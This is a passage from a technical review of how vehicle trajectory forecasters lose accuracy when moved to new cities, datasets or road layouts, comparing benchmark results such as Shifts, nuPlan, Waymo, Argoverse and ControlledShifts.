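where pₖ is the probability of path k and dₖₜ is its distance from the truth at time t, in metres. Lower values are better. A path that is far from the truth adds almost nothing to the sum, so a forecaster can cover an extra manoeuvre at little cost.

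For the oncoming car, the left-turn path was 0.3, 0.6 and 1.5 metres from the car's true path. Half the sum of the squared distances is 1.35, and the left turn's probability of 0.10 adds −ln 0.10 = 2.30, so cNLL is 3.65. Raising that probability to 0.70 would lower cNLL to 1.71. If the forecaster had left out the left turn and its best path had been the straight one, with a probability of 0.70, cNLL would have been about 45.5. In the two-point example, Malinin and colleagues give values of 1.09 for the correct forecast and 50.75 for the useless one (an exact calculation gives 1.19 and 50.5).

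Because cNLL squares position errors, a few very bad forecasts can also dominate its average. For the single behavioural-cloning model, cNLL rises by 64% between dry Moscow and the shifted evaluation set, from 60.20 to 98.82, while minADE rises by 31%. Percentage losses are therefore hard to interpret unless the metric is named. Wiederer and colleagues also criticise cNLL's fixed spread of 1 metre, because a forecaster should be able to express more uncertainty about some positions than others.

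### The 2021 challenge and a better forecaster

Yandex Research and academics from Oxford and Cambridge ran a competition on the benchmark at the NeurIPS 2021 machine learning conference. Across all three tasks, 50 participants joined the development phase, and 17 teams and individuals went on to the evaluation phase, according to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*. Alexei Postnikov won the motion forecasting track.

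The ranking depended on both the accuracy of the forecasts and how well the uncertainty estimates predicted where they would be wrong. The organisers replaced forecasts with the true paths, starting with those with the highest estimated uncertainty, and tracked how the average cNLL fell. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better.

The table gives pooled results on the evaluation set, with distances in metres. Wiederer and colleagues collected the figures for first and second place from the leaderboard in July 2023. A dash marks an entry with no confirmed value.

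| Forecaster | Challenge score | minADE | weightedADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: behavioural cloning, five models | 10.57 | 0.824 | 1.082 |
| Third place: Tseng and colleagues | 8.637 | – | – |
| Second place: Pustynnikov and Eremeev | 2.619 | 0.495 | 1.326 |
| First place: Postnikov | 2.571 | 0.526 | 1.850 |
| Later model: Wiederer and colleagues | 2.207 | 0.410 | 1.072 |

Postnikov used a vision transformer, a type of image-processing network, on a bird's-eye image of the scene, and trained an extra output to estimate the forecast's error. Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, note that large image models can be slow, and their own forecaster represents the scene as a graph. Tseng, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*, credit their result mainly to their loss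 function and to self-attention, which lets a network relate different parts of its input.

The top two entries have a much lower minADE than the baseline but a higher weightedADE. One would expect this if they spread their predicted paths over more manoeuvres, which cNLL favours and weightedADE penalises.

The published scores for these two entries combine Moscow and shifted cases, so they do not show whether either forecaster lost less accuracy in new cities. With a weight of 20% for shifted cases, the runner-up's minADE of 0.495 metres could come from an error of 0.495 in both groups, or from 0.450 in Moscow and 0.675, which is 50% higher, in the shifted cases.

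Wiederer and colleagues give separate scores for their later model, an adaptation of HiVT, a forecaster that represents lanes and tracks as short vectors and describes their positions relative to one another. Its minADE is 0.394 metres in dry Moscow and 0.473 in the shifted evaluation set, an increase of 20%. It is more accurate in the new conditions than any baseline in the first table is in Moscow. The shift adds 0.079 metres to its minADE, compared with 0.255 for the single behavioural-cloning model. Its minFDE rises by 29%, compared with 40% for that baseline.

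The improvement is much smaller by weightedADE. In Moscow, the new model and the behavioural-cloning ensemble are practically equal, at 1.031 and 1.028 metres. In the shifted cases, the new model is better, at 1.234 metres compared with 1.299. Its advantage is therefore mostly that one of its paths is close to the truth, and much less that it gives that path a high probability. The comparison does not show which design change helped, because the new model differs from the baselines in its input, network and training. The challenge score in the table comes from a variant with the fixed 1-metre spread that cNLL assumes.

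*Forecasting the Past* (April 2026) extends this forecaster with a way to detect shifted scenes without changing the forecasts. The benchmark's successor, *Shifts 2.0* (2022), added brain scans and data on cargo ships' power consumption, but no new driving scenes. All the shifted evaluation results above therefore come from forecasters trained in one city and tested in two others.

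## How much accuracy is lost when only the city changes, and when the whole dataset changes?

In tests by Feng and colleagues, a forecaster trained in one city and tested in another city of the same dataset had an error 65% higher, on average, than a forecaster trained in the test city. When they moved the same model between datasets, the average increase was 56%. But each dataset combines several cities, and training on several should help a forecaster predict better in a new place than training on one. Errors can also be large when the dataset changes but the cities stay the same. For both reasons, these figures don't show that place explains nearly all of the loss between datasets.

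Any percentage loss in accuracy depends on the baseline. One possible baseline is the forecaster's own error where it was trained, as in the 31% increase in error in the Shifts benchmark. Such a figure combines the effect of moving to a new place with any difference in difficulty between the two places.

The other baseline is the error of a local forecaster, which is the same model trained on data from the test location. Both forecasters are tested on the same scenes, so a hard city raises both errors. Below, "loss" means the increase in error over a local forecaster unless the text names another baseline. This measure has a weakness too, because a poorly trained local forecaster makes the loss look small.

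### Changing only the city

Feng and colleagues took 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan and trained AutoBot, a small forecaster with 1.5 million parameters, on each city separately. The sensors, labelling process and map format were the same for all three cities. The table gives brier-minFDE in metres.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
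|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The local forecaster is the best in every city. The loss ranges from 23%, for the Pittsburgh forecaster in Boston, to 104%, for the Singapore forecaster in Pittsburgh.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the direction of the move. Moving from Pittsburgh to Boston adds 0.5 metres to the error, while moving from Boston to Pittsburgh adds 1.7. The probability penalty can account for at most 1 metre of the 1.7, so at least 0.7 must come from forecast paths that end further from the true endpoint. The 0.5 metres added from Pittsburgh to Boston could come entirely from worse probabilities.

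Pittsburgh is the hardest of the three cities even for the forecaster trained there, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 metres. The other two forecasters make errors of 4.1 and 4.9 metres in Pittsburgh, so most of their error comes from something a forecaster can learn there but not in Boston or Singapore.

The Singapore forecaster has the worst average, which Feng and colleagues expected because people in Singapore drive on the left. Driving side probably matters, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. The Boston forecaster does better in Singapore (3.4) than in Pittsburgh (4.1), even though traffic keeps to the right in both Boston and Pittsburgh.

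These results come from one small model trained on little data, and the table doesn't show how much the figures would vary between training runs. nuPlan also has no official data split for forecasting. If training and test scenes from the same city share streets, the local forecasters' errors are too low, which makes the accuracy loss from changing cities look larger than it is.

Selzer and Flohr ran a similar test on the drone recordings in DeepUrban. They used ScePT, a model that forecasts groups of interacting road users together, and limited it to one predicted path per road user. The table gives the distance in metres between vehicles' predicted and true positions after 4 seconds. A dash marks a pair without a published result.

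| Training sites | Tested in Munich | Tested on all three German sites | Tested in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| All three German sites | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| German sites and San Francisco | – | 0.98 | 0.60 |

In San Francisco, the forecaster trained on all three German sites has a 63% higher error than the one also trained on San Francisco. However, the forecaster trained on Munich does better in San Francisco than on the German sites as a whole. The German average includes Munich, where this forecaster's error is only 0.68 metres, so its combined error on the other two sites, a car park in Sindelfingen and a suburban junction in Stuttgart, must be above 1.14 metres. These two sites seem to be hard in themselves, because the error on the German sites is still 0.98 metres when all three are in the training data.

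Adding those two sites to the Munich data also raised the forecast error in San Francisco from 0.80 to 0.98 metres, so more data from the home country does not always help abroad. The San Francisco result is uncertain, though, because only about 21 of that site's 211 usable scenes are in the validation set behind these figures.

DeepUrban's training and validation scenes come from the same sites, so the improvement from 0.98 to 0.60 metres could come as much from learning one San Francisco junction as from learning how people drive in the city. Selzer and Flohr did not train a forecaster on San Francisco alone, so the table cannot show whether a forecaster loses more accuracy when moved from San Francisco to Germany or from Germany to San Francisco.

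Pedestrian forecasts hardly changed. Their error in San Francisco was 0.41 metres without local training data and 0.38 with it.

### Changing the whole dataset

Before comparing datasets, Feng and colleagues removed the differences they could. Every forecaster received 2 seconds of history and predicted the next 6 seconds, at ten positions per second. For each road user, the input contained two-dimensional position, velocity, heading, acceleration and type. They left out information that some datasets lack, such as vehicle dimensions. They also limited the maps to the same features within 100 metres and interpolated the lines to one point every 0.5 metres.

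Interpolation gives maps the same format but cannot restore missing detail. If the original map has one point per metre on a curve, the new points lie on straight lines between the original points. None of these steps removes tracking errors, which differ between datasets.

The researchers then tested MTR (60.1 million parameters), Wayformer (16.5 million) and the smaller AutoBot. Each cell below gives their brier-minFDE in that order.

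| Training data (number of examples) | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes (32,000) | 2.86 / 3.06 / 3.36 | 4.50 / 4.68 / 4.48 | 7.38 / 7.16 / 6.89 |
| Argoverse 2 (180,000) | 3.72 / 3.69 / 4.35 | 2.08 / 2.38 / 2.51 | 4.68 / 4.80 / 4.43 |
| Waymo (1,800,000) | 3.10 / 3.12 / 3.73 | 3.63 / 3.60 / 3.23 | 2.13 / 2.10 / 2.47 |

The local forecaster again has the lowest error on every test set, but its margin varies widely. On Waymo, MTR trained on nuScenes has 3.5 times the local forecaster's error. On nuScenes, the error of MTR trained on Waymo is only 8% higher than the local forecaster's.

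The 8% gap is small partly because the local forecaster was weak, having trained on only 32,000 nuScenes examples. When Feng and colleagues trained MTR on all three datasets together, its error on nuScenes fell to 2.27. The error of the forecaster trained on Waymo alone is 37% higher than that.

Selzer and Flohr's results on nuScenes need the same caution. Their model trained on 505 Munich scenes had a final error of 3.05 metres for vehicles on nuScenes, compared with 3.00 for the local forecaster. This small gap is weak evidence of good transfer from Germany to Boston and Singapore, because the local forecaster was far from the best that the model could do. Training on both datasets lowered the error to 1.67 metres.

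Forecasters trained on Waymo transfer best in this comparison, followed by those trained on Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. Feng and colleagues checked whether dataset size alone explained this order by repeating the test for AutoBot with 30,000 examples from each dataset, and the order stayed the same. They attribute the order to variety in the data. Waymo has about twice the share of turns of the other two datasets, and about 24% of its cases have a Kalman difficulty below 10 metres, compared with 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

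As in DeepUrban, pedestrian forecasts lose less accuracy than vehicle forecasts. With the full datasets, AutoBot's accuracy loss from Waymo to Argoverse 2 is 14% for pedestrians and 29% for vehicles. In the other direction, it is 25% for pedestrians and 79% for vehicles.

### Predicting which datasets transfer well

Training on varied traffic probably covers most of what a narrower dataset contains, but training on the narrower dataset leaves out much of the varied traffic. Westny and colleagues built a similarity measure that accounts for this asymmetry. They trained one network on 24 datasets to describe each road user's movement and surroundings with 32 numbers, then fitted a normal distribution to the resulting points for each dataset.

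To compare two clouds, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. For two one-dimensional normal distributions with the same mean, it is

D = ln(s₂ / s₁) + s₁² / (2s₂²) − ½

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the test data and s₂ that of the training data. If the training data are three times as spread out as the test data, D is 0.65. If the test data are three times as spread out, D is 2.90. The real measure uses 32 dimensions and gives much larger values. It is 358 when Waymo is the training set and nuScenes the test set, and 36,602 the other way round, which fits Feng and colleagues' uneven results for this pair.

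Westny and colleagues then trained a reduced version of the forecaster QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. They measured error by minADE over 3 seconds. The rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.811, where 1 would mean that ranking the pairs by divergence gives the same order as ranking them by error.

The correlation is strong, but it does not show that the measure predicts losses between similar cities equally well, because the 24 datasets include pedestrian areas and motorways, which are easy to tell apart. The errors are also not measured relative to those of a local forecaster, so they partly reflect how fast people move in the test data. Average speeds alone gave a correlation of 0.624. The researchers also used the correlation to choose some settings of the similarity measure, which probably inflates the result slightly.

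The measure was still useful for choosing training data. For 83.3% of the test datasets, the training set with the lowest divergence was among the three that worked best. Choosing that set gave an error 21% above that of the best choice on average, while choosing the dataset with the closest average speed gave an error 69.5% above the best.

Choosing the largest dataset, which is Waymo for every test set except Waymo itself, was much worse, at 243% above the best. Feng and colleagues' ranking therefore holds for three datasets recorded by cars, mostly in cities, but Waymo is not the best training set everywhere. Waymo was also one of the hardest test sets in the larger study, and only forecasters trained on Argoverse 1 and Lyft Level 5 came reasonably close to good results on it.

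### Do forecasters trained on Waymo transfer well or badly?

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, seem to contradict Feng and colleagues. They expected training on the larger Waymo dataset to make forecasters more robust. Instead, they found that forecasters trained on Waymo did poorly on Argoverse 2, and most had a larger increase in error than those that moved in the opposite direction. The two teams prepared their data differently:

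| | Feng and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| History and forecast | 2 s and 6 s | 5 s and 4.1 s |
| Waymo training examples | 1,800,000 | 472,235 |
| Road users to forecast | Vehicles | One fully observed road user per scene |
| Map | Lane centres, road lines, crosswalks, speed bumps, stop signs | Lane segments and crosswalks |
| Models | MTR, Wayformer, AutoBot | QCNet, Forecast-MAE, EP |
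| Main metrics | brier-minFDE | minADE and minFDE, for one path and for six |
| Main comparison | Forecasters with different training data on the same test set | The same forecaster at home and away |

The last row explains much of the conflict. Yao and colleagues measure how much a forecaster's error rises above its error on the dataset it was trained on. Their figures for EP-Q, a version of their own small model, also allow a comparison with one trained on the new dataset. The table gives the average distance in metres between the single predicted path and the true path.

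| Direction | Error at home | Error away | Local forecaster's error | Increase over home | Increase over local forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 to Waymo | 1.161 | 1.139 | 0.821 | −2% | 39% |
| Waymo to Argoverse 2 | 0.821 | 1.464 | 1.161 | 78% | 26% |

When the forecaster is trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, or the reverse, its error is about 0.3 metres higher than that of a forecaster trained on the test dataset. The percentage increase is smaller when it trains on Waymo. If its error is instead compared with its error on its own training dataset, it seems to lose no accuracy moving to Waymo and a great deal moving to Argoverse 2, because Argoverse 2 is the harder test in this set-up, even for a forecaster trained on it.

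The longer history made Waymo's test easier. Waymo's own challenge starts the forecast after 1.1 seconds, while Yao and colleagues start it after 5 seconds, when a road user may already have begun the turn or braking that made the scene interesting. Feng and colleagues use a 2-second history, which delays the start by only a second or two.

To check this explanation, Yao and colleagues compared real movements in Waymo with movement at a constant speed and heading. They calculated

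d = (displacement over 4.1 s) / (initial speed × 4.1 s)

separately along and across the road user's initial direction. A road user who keeps going straight at the same speed gets the values 1 and 0. The values spread more widely around this point when the forecast starts after 1.1 seconds than after 5, so the later start does make the task easier.

Their other explanation is that a forecaster trained on clean tracks may perform poorly on noisy ones. They had found in earlier work that Waymo's tracks are cleaner than those in Argoverse 2. They do not establish how much each explanation contributes. QCNet's result is also harder to interpret because memory limits forced them to restrict it to the 50 road users and 80 map elements nearest to the recording vehicle when training on Waymo.

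The two sets of results are similar for the move from Waymo to Argoverse 2, with large losses of accuracy in both. Measured by minFDE with six paths, the loss in Feng and colleagues' tests is 87% for MTR, 79% for Wayformer and 42% for AutoBot. In Yao and colleagues' tests, it is 73% for both QCNet and Forecast-MAE, and 30% for EP-Q. Feng and colleagues' ranking means only that forecasters trained on nuScenes lose even more on Argoverse 2.

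### From American to Korean roads

The datasets compared so far come mostly from the United States. In *COTTA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) took a QCNet model trained on Argoverse 2 and tested it on vehicles in Daejeon and Sejong, South Korea. With no Korean training data, the model had a minADE of 0.767 metres and a minFDE of 1.460 metres over a 4-second forecast.

Park and colleagues see this as a clear effect of the move to Korea, but they give no error for the same model on American data over the same 4 seconds. The closest figure comes from Yao and colleagues, whose QCNet had a minFDE of 0.701 metres on Argoverse 2 over 4.1 seconds. The error on the Korean data is about twice as high. However, Yao and colleagues trained their model for that shorter forecast and gave it 5 seconds of history, while the model tested on the Korean data was trained with 5 seconds of history but received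 only 2.

Comparing the imported model with a local forecaster gives conflicting results. QCNet trained only on the Korean data had a minADE of 0.540 metres, and the imported model's was 42% higher. But the local forecaster's minFDE was 2.720 metres, nearly twice that of the imported model. The local forecaster's training may have gone wrong, because its minFDE was five times its minADE, while the ratio in the other three Korean results is between 1.9 and 3.5.

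Further training on Korean data lowered the imported model's minFDE from 1.460 metres to as little as 0.444. The improvement of about 1 metre came from adapting to the shorter history and new map format as well as to Korean traffic.

### How much of the loss comes from place?

Argoverse 1 and 2 provide a useful test because both cities in Argoverse 1, Pittsburgh and Miami, are also in Argoverse 2. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) tested four forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 against Argoverse 1 data without further training. The table gives minFDE in metres.

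| Forecaster | Argoverse 2 test set, after 6 s | Argoverse 1 validation set, after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| DeMo | 1.17 | 2.03 |
| DONUT | 1.16 | 1.58 |
| QCNet | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| MoCAR | 1.17 | 1.24 |

All four forecasters have a larger error on Argoverse 1 after 3 seconds than on Argoverse 2 after 6, although errors normally grow with time. Their training data already included these cities, but Argoverse 1 has 2 seconds of history instead of 5 and uses different labels for road users. Xu and colleagues also had to calculate speeds and headings from smoothed positions. They found that adding noise to the positions during training improved the results on Argoverse 1, which suggests that differences in the tracks caused part of the larger error.

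This test does not completely isolate the effect of format, because the two datasets may cover different streets in Pittsburgh and Miami, and their makers selected scenes in different ways. Still, it shows that a large error on another dataset does not prove a difference between cities. The effect also varies greatly between models. DeMo and MoCAR are equally accurate on Argoverse 2, but DeMo's error on Argoverse 1 is 64% higher than MoCAR's.

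Scene selection can explain only part of the largest loss in Feng and colleagues' table. MTR trained on nuScenes has an error of 2.86 metres on nuScenes and 7.38 on Waymo. Its nuScenes error is 2.73 metres for cases with a Kalman difficulty below 30 metres, 4.52 for those between 30 and 50, and 4.25 for those between 50 and 100. Even if every Waymo case belonged to the group with the highest error, the change in difficulty would raise the average only to 4.52 metres. At least 63% of the increase must therefore come from higher errors on cases of similar difficulty. The cause could be location, speed, tracking, map format or some feature of the selected scenes that Kalman difficulty does not capture.

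Subtracting the loss between cities from the loss between datasets also doesn't isolate the effect of sensors and formats. With AutoBot, the average loss is 1.45 metres between the nuPlan cities and 1.76 metres between datasets of equal size, a difference of 0.31 metres. But the first test trained on 10,000 examples from one city, while the second trained on 30,000 examples, usually from several cities. Training on more cities may have reduced the effect of place in the second test, so other causes may account for more than 0.31 metres of its loss.

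The published results therefore don't support a single percentage for how much of the lost accuracy is due to place. They show that changing only the city can double a small forecaster's error, and that changing the dataset can cause large errors even in cities included in the training data.

Existing recordings would allow a more direct test, because nuScenes and nuPlan both cover Boston and Singapore. A researcher could train a forecaster on Boston scenes from nuPlan and test it on Singapore scenes from nuPlan, which would change only the city; Boston scenes from nuScenes, which would change only the dataset; and Singapore scenes from nuScenes, which would change both. The baseline for each test would be a forecaster trained on the same number of examples from the city and dataset being tested.

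## Is the loss caused by road layout or by how people drive?

Unfamiliar road layouts can raise forecasting errors even when the drivers come from the same cities as those in the training data. In a controlled test from August 2026, four forecasters had errors 7% to 29% higher on layouts that were missing from their training data. There seems to be no comparable figure for driving habits. Researchers can test the effect of layout by redrawing a map or setting some layouts aside, but they cannot easily find two places with the same roads and different drivers.

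A held-out city changes road layout and driving habits together, and the two also affect each other. *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (2023), a study of Chinese traffic, gives two reasons for a forecaster's errors on right turns. One is geometric, because the path bends sharply. The other is a traffic rule, because lights hold up right-turning drivers less than others, so they go faster. Either could cause a forecaster to do badly on right turns in a new city.

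### Withholding one type of layout

*ControlledShifts* splits about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's dataset in several ways. For each split, a function describes every scene by some property, and a rule withholds one region of the resulting distribution as the test set. Of all the scenes, 70% are used for training, 15% for validation and the withheld 15% for testing.

The Environments test withholds road layouts. It first turns each scene's map into a graph, a network of nodes and links. It then describes the graph with a method called NetLSD, which treats the graph as if heat were spreading along its links and calculates how much heat remains at its starting points after a time t:

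h(t) = Σⱼ exp(−λⱼt)

The eigenvalues λⱼ depend on how the nodes connect. A chain of four nodes, like a simple corridor, has eigenvalues 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, so h(3) is 1.24. A central node connected to three others, like a small junction, has eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2, so h(3) is 1.10. Neither result is corrected for graph size. At short times, h mostly reflects local connections, and at long times it reflects the overall structure.

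A clustering algorithm then sorts the descriptions into ten groups by repeatedly merging similar ones. The test set consists of the groups with the highest silhouette scores, meaning their scenes are similar to each other and clearly different from the rest. In the published examples, the test scenes are long, sparse corridors where most traffic goes straight, while the complex junctions remain in the training data.

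Two other tests in the suite concern traffic. BackgroundAgents uses human labels of which road users influence the self-driving car. It withholds the scenes with the most irrelevant road users and then deletes those road users, which ideally should not change the forecast. EgoSafeShift withholds the scenes with the highest safety-relevance scores. It adapts a method from *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) that also scores what would have happened if a driver had continued along the lane at a constant speed, so a scene can count as risky even if the driver braked in time.

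The table gives the change in brier-minFDE from the validation scenes to the test scenes. The control splits the scenes at random. The Naive model receives only a vehicle's own past track, with no map and no data on other road users.

| Forecaster (millions of parameters) | Control | Environments | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (0.6) | +1.2% | −4.2% | +11.4% | +2.9% |
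| AutoBot (1.5) | −0.6% | +28.7% | +21.7% | +17.0% |
| SceneTransformer (7.6) | +0.9% | +16.7% | +23.4% | +7.8% |
| Wayformer (15.1) | +0.5% | +7.9% | +20.2% | +9.8% |
| MTR, reduced (27.2) | +0.0% | +7.3% | +21.2% | +8.8% |
| Mean of all five | +0.4% | +11.3% | +19.6% | +9.3% |

A random split causes almost no loss in the control, so the larger changes come from the choice of scenes. Without the Naive model, the mean loss on new layouts is 15%. Larger models lose less, but four models of different designs are too few to show that size is the reason. AutoBot's result may also be unreliable, because its average error in the control is nearly as large as its final error, while for the other three map-based models the final error is more than 2.6 times the average.

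The Environments figures may understate the loss, because the withheld layouts seem to be easier. The Naive model receives no road information, yet its error is 4.2% lower on them, so vehicles there probably move more predictably. If the other forecasters' error would also have been 4.2% lower had these layouts been familiar, the new layouts raise MTR's error by about 12% and AutoBot's by about 34%. This correction is rough, because the Naive model's miss rate is 6.7% higher on the same scenes. A better baseline would be the same forecaster trained on a random sample of all layouts and tested on the same corridors.

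The test also covers only the move from varied road layouts to simple ones. A forecaster that moves from a city of straight, wide roads to an old town centre faces the opposite change. Feng and colleagues' results for Waymo and nuScenes suggest that this change could reduce accuracy more, since the narrower dataset was much worse for training.

The test also does not hold driving entirely constant. Traffic is faster in the corridors than at the junctions, and the corridors might come mostly from one or two of Waymo's six cities, which is hard to check without city labels.

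The mean loss on BackgroundAgents is nearly twice that on the layout test, but this does not establish that traffic matters more than layout. The Naive model never receives the other road users as input, so deleting them cannot affect it, yet its error still rises by 11.4%. About half of the loss may therefore come from the withheld scenes being harder. Although each test withholds an extreme 15% of scenes, there is also no way to tell whether an unusual road graph is as big a change as an unusually crowded street.

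### Scoring robustness across several tests

A weak forecaster may lose little accuracy because it had little to lose. *ControlledShifts* therefore gives each forecaster two scores, one for quality and one for stability. For a single metric, both have the form

score = √[(reference error on familiar scenes / model's error on familiar scenes) × (reference error on withheld scenes / model's error on withheld scenes)]

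The final quality and stability scores compare a forecaster's errors with those of a reference, averaged over five metrics. The reference is the Naive model for quality and the same forecaster trained and tested on the random split for stability. A score above 1 means the forecaster has lower errors than the reference.

On the Environments test, Wayformer's brier-minFDE is 3.200 metres on familiar layouts and 3.452 on withheld ones, compared with 8.409 and 8.054 for the Naive model. The Naive model's error is therefore 2.63 times Wayformer's on familiar layouts and 2.33 times on withheld ones, and Wayformer's quality on this metric is the geometric mean of those ratios, √(2.63 × 2.33) = 2.48. Wayformer has the highest quality across all the tests, and the stability ranking is nearly the reverse of the quality ranking.

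The stability score can hide a loss. MTR scores 1.009 on Environments, which looks like a slight gain, even though its displacement errors are 7% to 10% higher on the withheld layouts. This happens because the formula gives familiar and withheld scenes equal weight, and a drop in the rate of forecast collisions offsets the larger displacement errors.

Quality depends heavily on the Naive model, whose error is about 8.4 metres over all the scenes in Environments and 11.2 to 11.4 metres in the control. Both tests divide the same 45,000 scenes, so the difference probably comes from training, since the researchers trained each model only once per test. Repeated training runs would show how much of the other differences is also due to chance.

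### An earlier split by road geometry

*Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (Ye, Zhou and Wang, 2023), which preceded *ControlledShifts*, tested models on Argoverse 1 road layouts withheld from training. It described each scene by 21 features, such as the angle of the lanes and the position of lane boundaries, compressed these to two numbers, and sorted the scenes into ten clusters. Seven clusters were used for training and validation, and three for testing.

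minFDE rose by 5% for LaneGCN, 12% for WIMP and 15% for HiVT, the three strongest models tested. It rose by 170% for a simple method that looks up similar past tracks. These models are now old, but the losses for the better ones are of the same order as those of Wayformer and MTR three years later.

When Ye and colleagues described positions by distance along and across the lane (Frenet coordinates), HiVT's loss fell from 15% to 2%. The scenes and drivers were the same, so most of the original loss probably came from how the model handled the shape of the road. However, the split may not depend on roads alone, because Stoler and colleagues report that the features used to make it also include the extent of the vehicles' tracks.

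### Bending the road under the same traffic

Another way to isolate layout is to take a recorded scene and change its road. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, did this with scenes from Argoverse 1. They shifted each point of the map sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead of the car it lies:

(x, y) → (x, y + f(x − b))

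where x is the distance ahead, y is the distance to the side and b is 5 metres. The function f is zero behind that border, so the road behind the car stays as it was. The researchers moved all the tracks in the same way, which keeps the vehicles on the road.

In one example, f is 0.002 times the cube of the distance for the first 10 metres, and the road then continues in a straight line, which produces a turn of about 31 degrees. Other functions produce two opposite turns or a winding road.

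A car cannot take a sharp bend at any speed, so Bahari and colleagues slow down the recorded history if it exceeds

v = √(μgR)

where μ is the friction coefficient (0.7), g is gravity and R is the smallest radius of the bend. The bend in the example has a radius of about 13 metres, which gives a limit of about 34 km/h. This is the speed at which the tyres would start to slip, and most drivers would slow down well before reaching it. Some of the histories therefore show cars approaching a bend faster than real drivers would, which gives the forecaster a misleading clue.

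For each scene and forecaster, the researchers searched for the bend that sent the forecast furthest off the road. With these worst-case bends, the share of scenes with at least one forecast point off the road rose from 1% to 66% for LaneGCN, from 1% to 63% for WIMP and from 2% to 82% for DATF. With the mildest bends, the rate for LaneGCN was only 8%.

A simple rule-based model that follows the centre of the lane stayed on the road in practically every scene, so the bends are drivable and the map contains the information needed to predict a path around them. Bahari and colleagues suspect that in most training scenes a car's past movement is enough to predict where it will go, so the models learn to rely too little on the map. If they are right, part of the loss in a new city comes from poor use of the map rather than from not knowing how local people drive.

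A search of maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for places that resemble the generated roads also found real locations where LaneGCN's forecast left the road. These examples show that such roads exist, but not how common they are.

Later work repeated the test with newer models. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) averaged over all the road changes instead of searching for the worst. Wayformer's off-road score rose to 3.3 times its original value on nuScenes and 6.1 times on Argoverse 2. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested the HPTR forecaster on altered versions of 100 Argoverse 2 scenes, and its off-road rate rose from 1.5% to 66%. A version restricted to paths between the road's boundaries left the road in 1% of cases, though staying on the road does not guarantee the right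 turn or speed.

LaneGCN did only 5% worse in Ye and colleagues' test, but its forecasts left the road in 66% of Bahari and colleagues' scenes. These results are compatible because Ye and colleagues used real road layouts and scored the best of six forecast paths, while Bahari and colleagues used the most damaging bend and scored the single most probable path. A new city contains some roads where the forecaster would fail, but the average loss there depends on how often cars use those roads.

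Altering scenes works less well for testing the effect of driving habits. *Stay on Track* (2023) points out that if researchers make a car swerve within its lane, a model may be reasonable to predict that it will move into the opposite lane. When researchers alter the road, a forecast that leaves the road is clearly wrong, but when they alter a car's behaviour, they can't judge the forecast without knowing what a real driver would do next.

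### Left-hand and right-hand traffic

The available tests of driving side also change other factors. In *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022) trained on nuScenes scenes from Singapore without roundabouts or big streets and used Boston scenes with roundabouts as shifted data, so both driving side and road layout change. The labels describe whole scenes, so some of the roundabout scenes also contain straight roads.

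The model in *Physically constrained short-term vehicle trajectory forecasting with naive semantic maps* (2020) sometimes predicted a car on the wrong side of the road. The researchers suspected that this happened because the training data mixed left-hand and right-hand traffic, but they did not test the idea by training on each kind separately.

Feng and colleagues' nuPlan results show only that driving side cannot explain the whole loss between cities, so its own effect remains unknown. A researcher could measure it by mirroring every test scene from one city. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which rotation cannot do, and leaves distances, speeds and reactions unchanged. Any increase in error on the mirrored scenes would come from the change of side, provided the forecaster had not trained on mirrored scenes.

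### Similar roads with different drivers

To isolate driving habits, a study needs similar roads in different places. Motorways suit this because their layouts vary less than those of city streets. *Vehicle Behavior Prediction and Generalization Using Imbalanced Learning Techniques* (2021) used two American motorways, US-101 and Interstate 80, whose recorded sections are similar in structure but differ in traffic behaviour.

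Westny and colleagues learned a representation of 24 datasets in which three sets of German motorway recordings overlap, and they attribute the overlap to regional driving patterns. But AD4CHE, a set of Chinese motorway recordings, lies close to the recordings from two American motorways. If national driving customs were the main influence, the Chinese and American recordings should be further apart.

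Congestion is a more likely explanation for that pair. Both American recordings cover mild to heavy congestion, and AD4CHE also concentrates on congested roads. Drivers in slow, dense traffic have few choices, wherever they are. Higher speeds or similar recording methods, rather than driving customs, could also explain the German overlap. These clusters show that traffic differs between similar roads, but not that people react differently to the same situation.

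The INTERACTION dataset would allow a more direct comparison because it includes roundabouts and recordings from four countries. Westny and colleagues do not separate its results by country. A researcher could match cars that approach a roundabout at the same speed and with the same gap in traffic, then compare how often they enter in each country. A difference between countries would be evidence of a concept shift.

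Park and colleagues describe aggressive lane changes and frequent cut-ins as typical of Korean traffic, but they do not measure how much more common these are than in the American data. Their training results are consistent with a difference in driving behaviour, but fit other explanations equally well. They obtained the lowest error by retraining only QCNet's decoder, which produces the forecast paths, and leaving its encoder, which interprets the scene, unchanged. What the model learned about roads from the American data may have carried over while what it learned about drivers' responses did not, but the decoder also had to adapt to the new data format.

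### Why the loss may not divide into two parts

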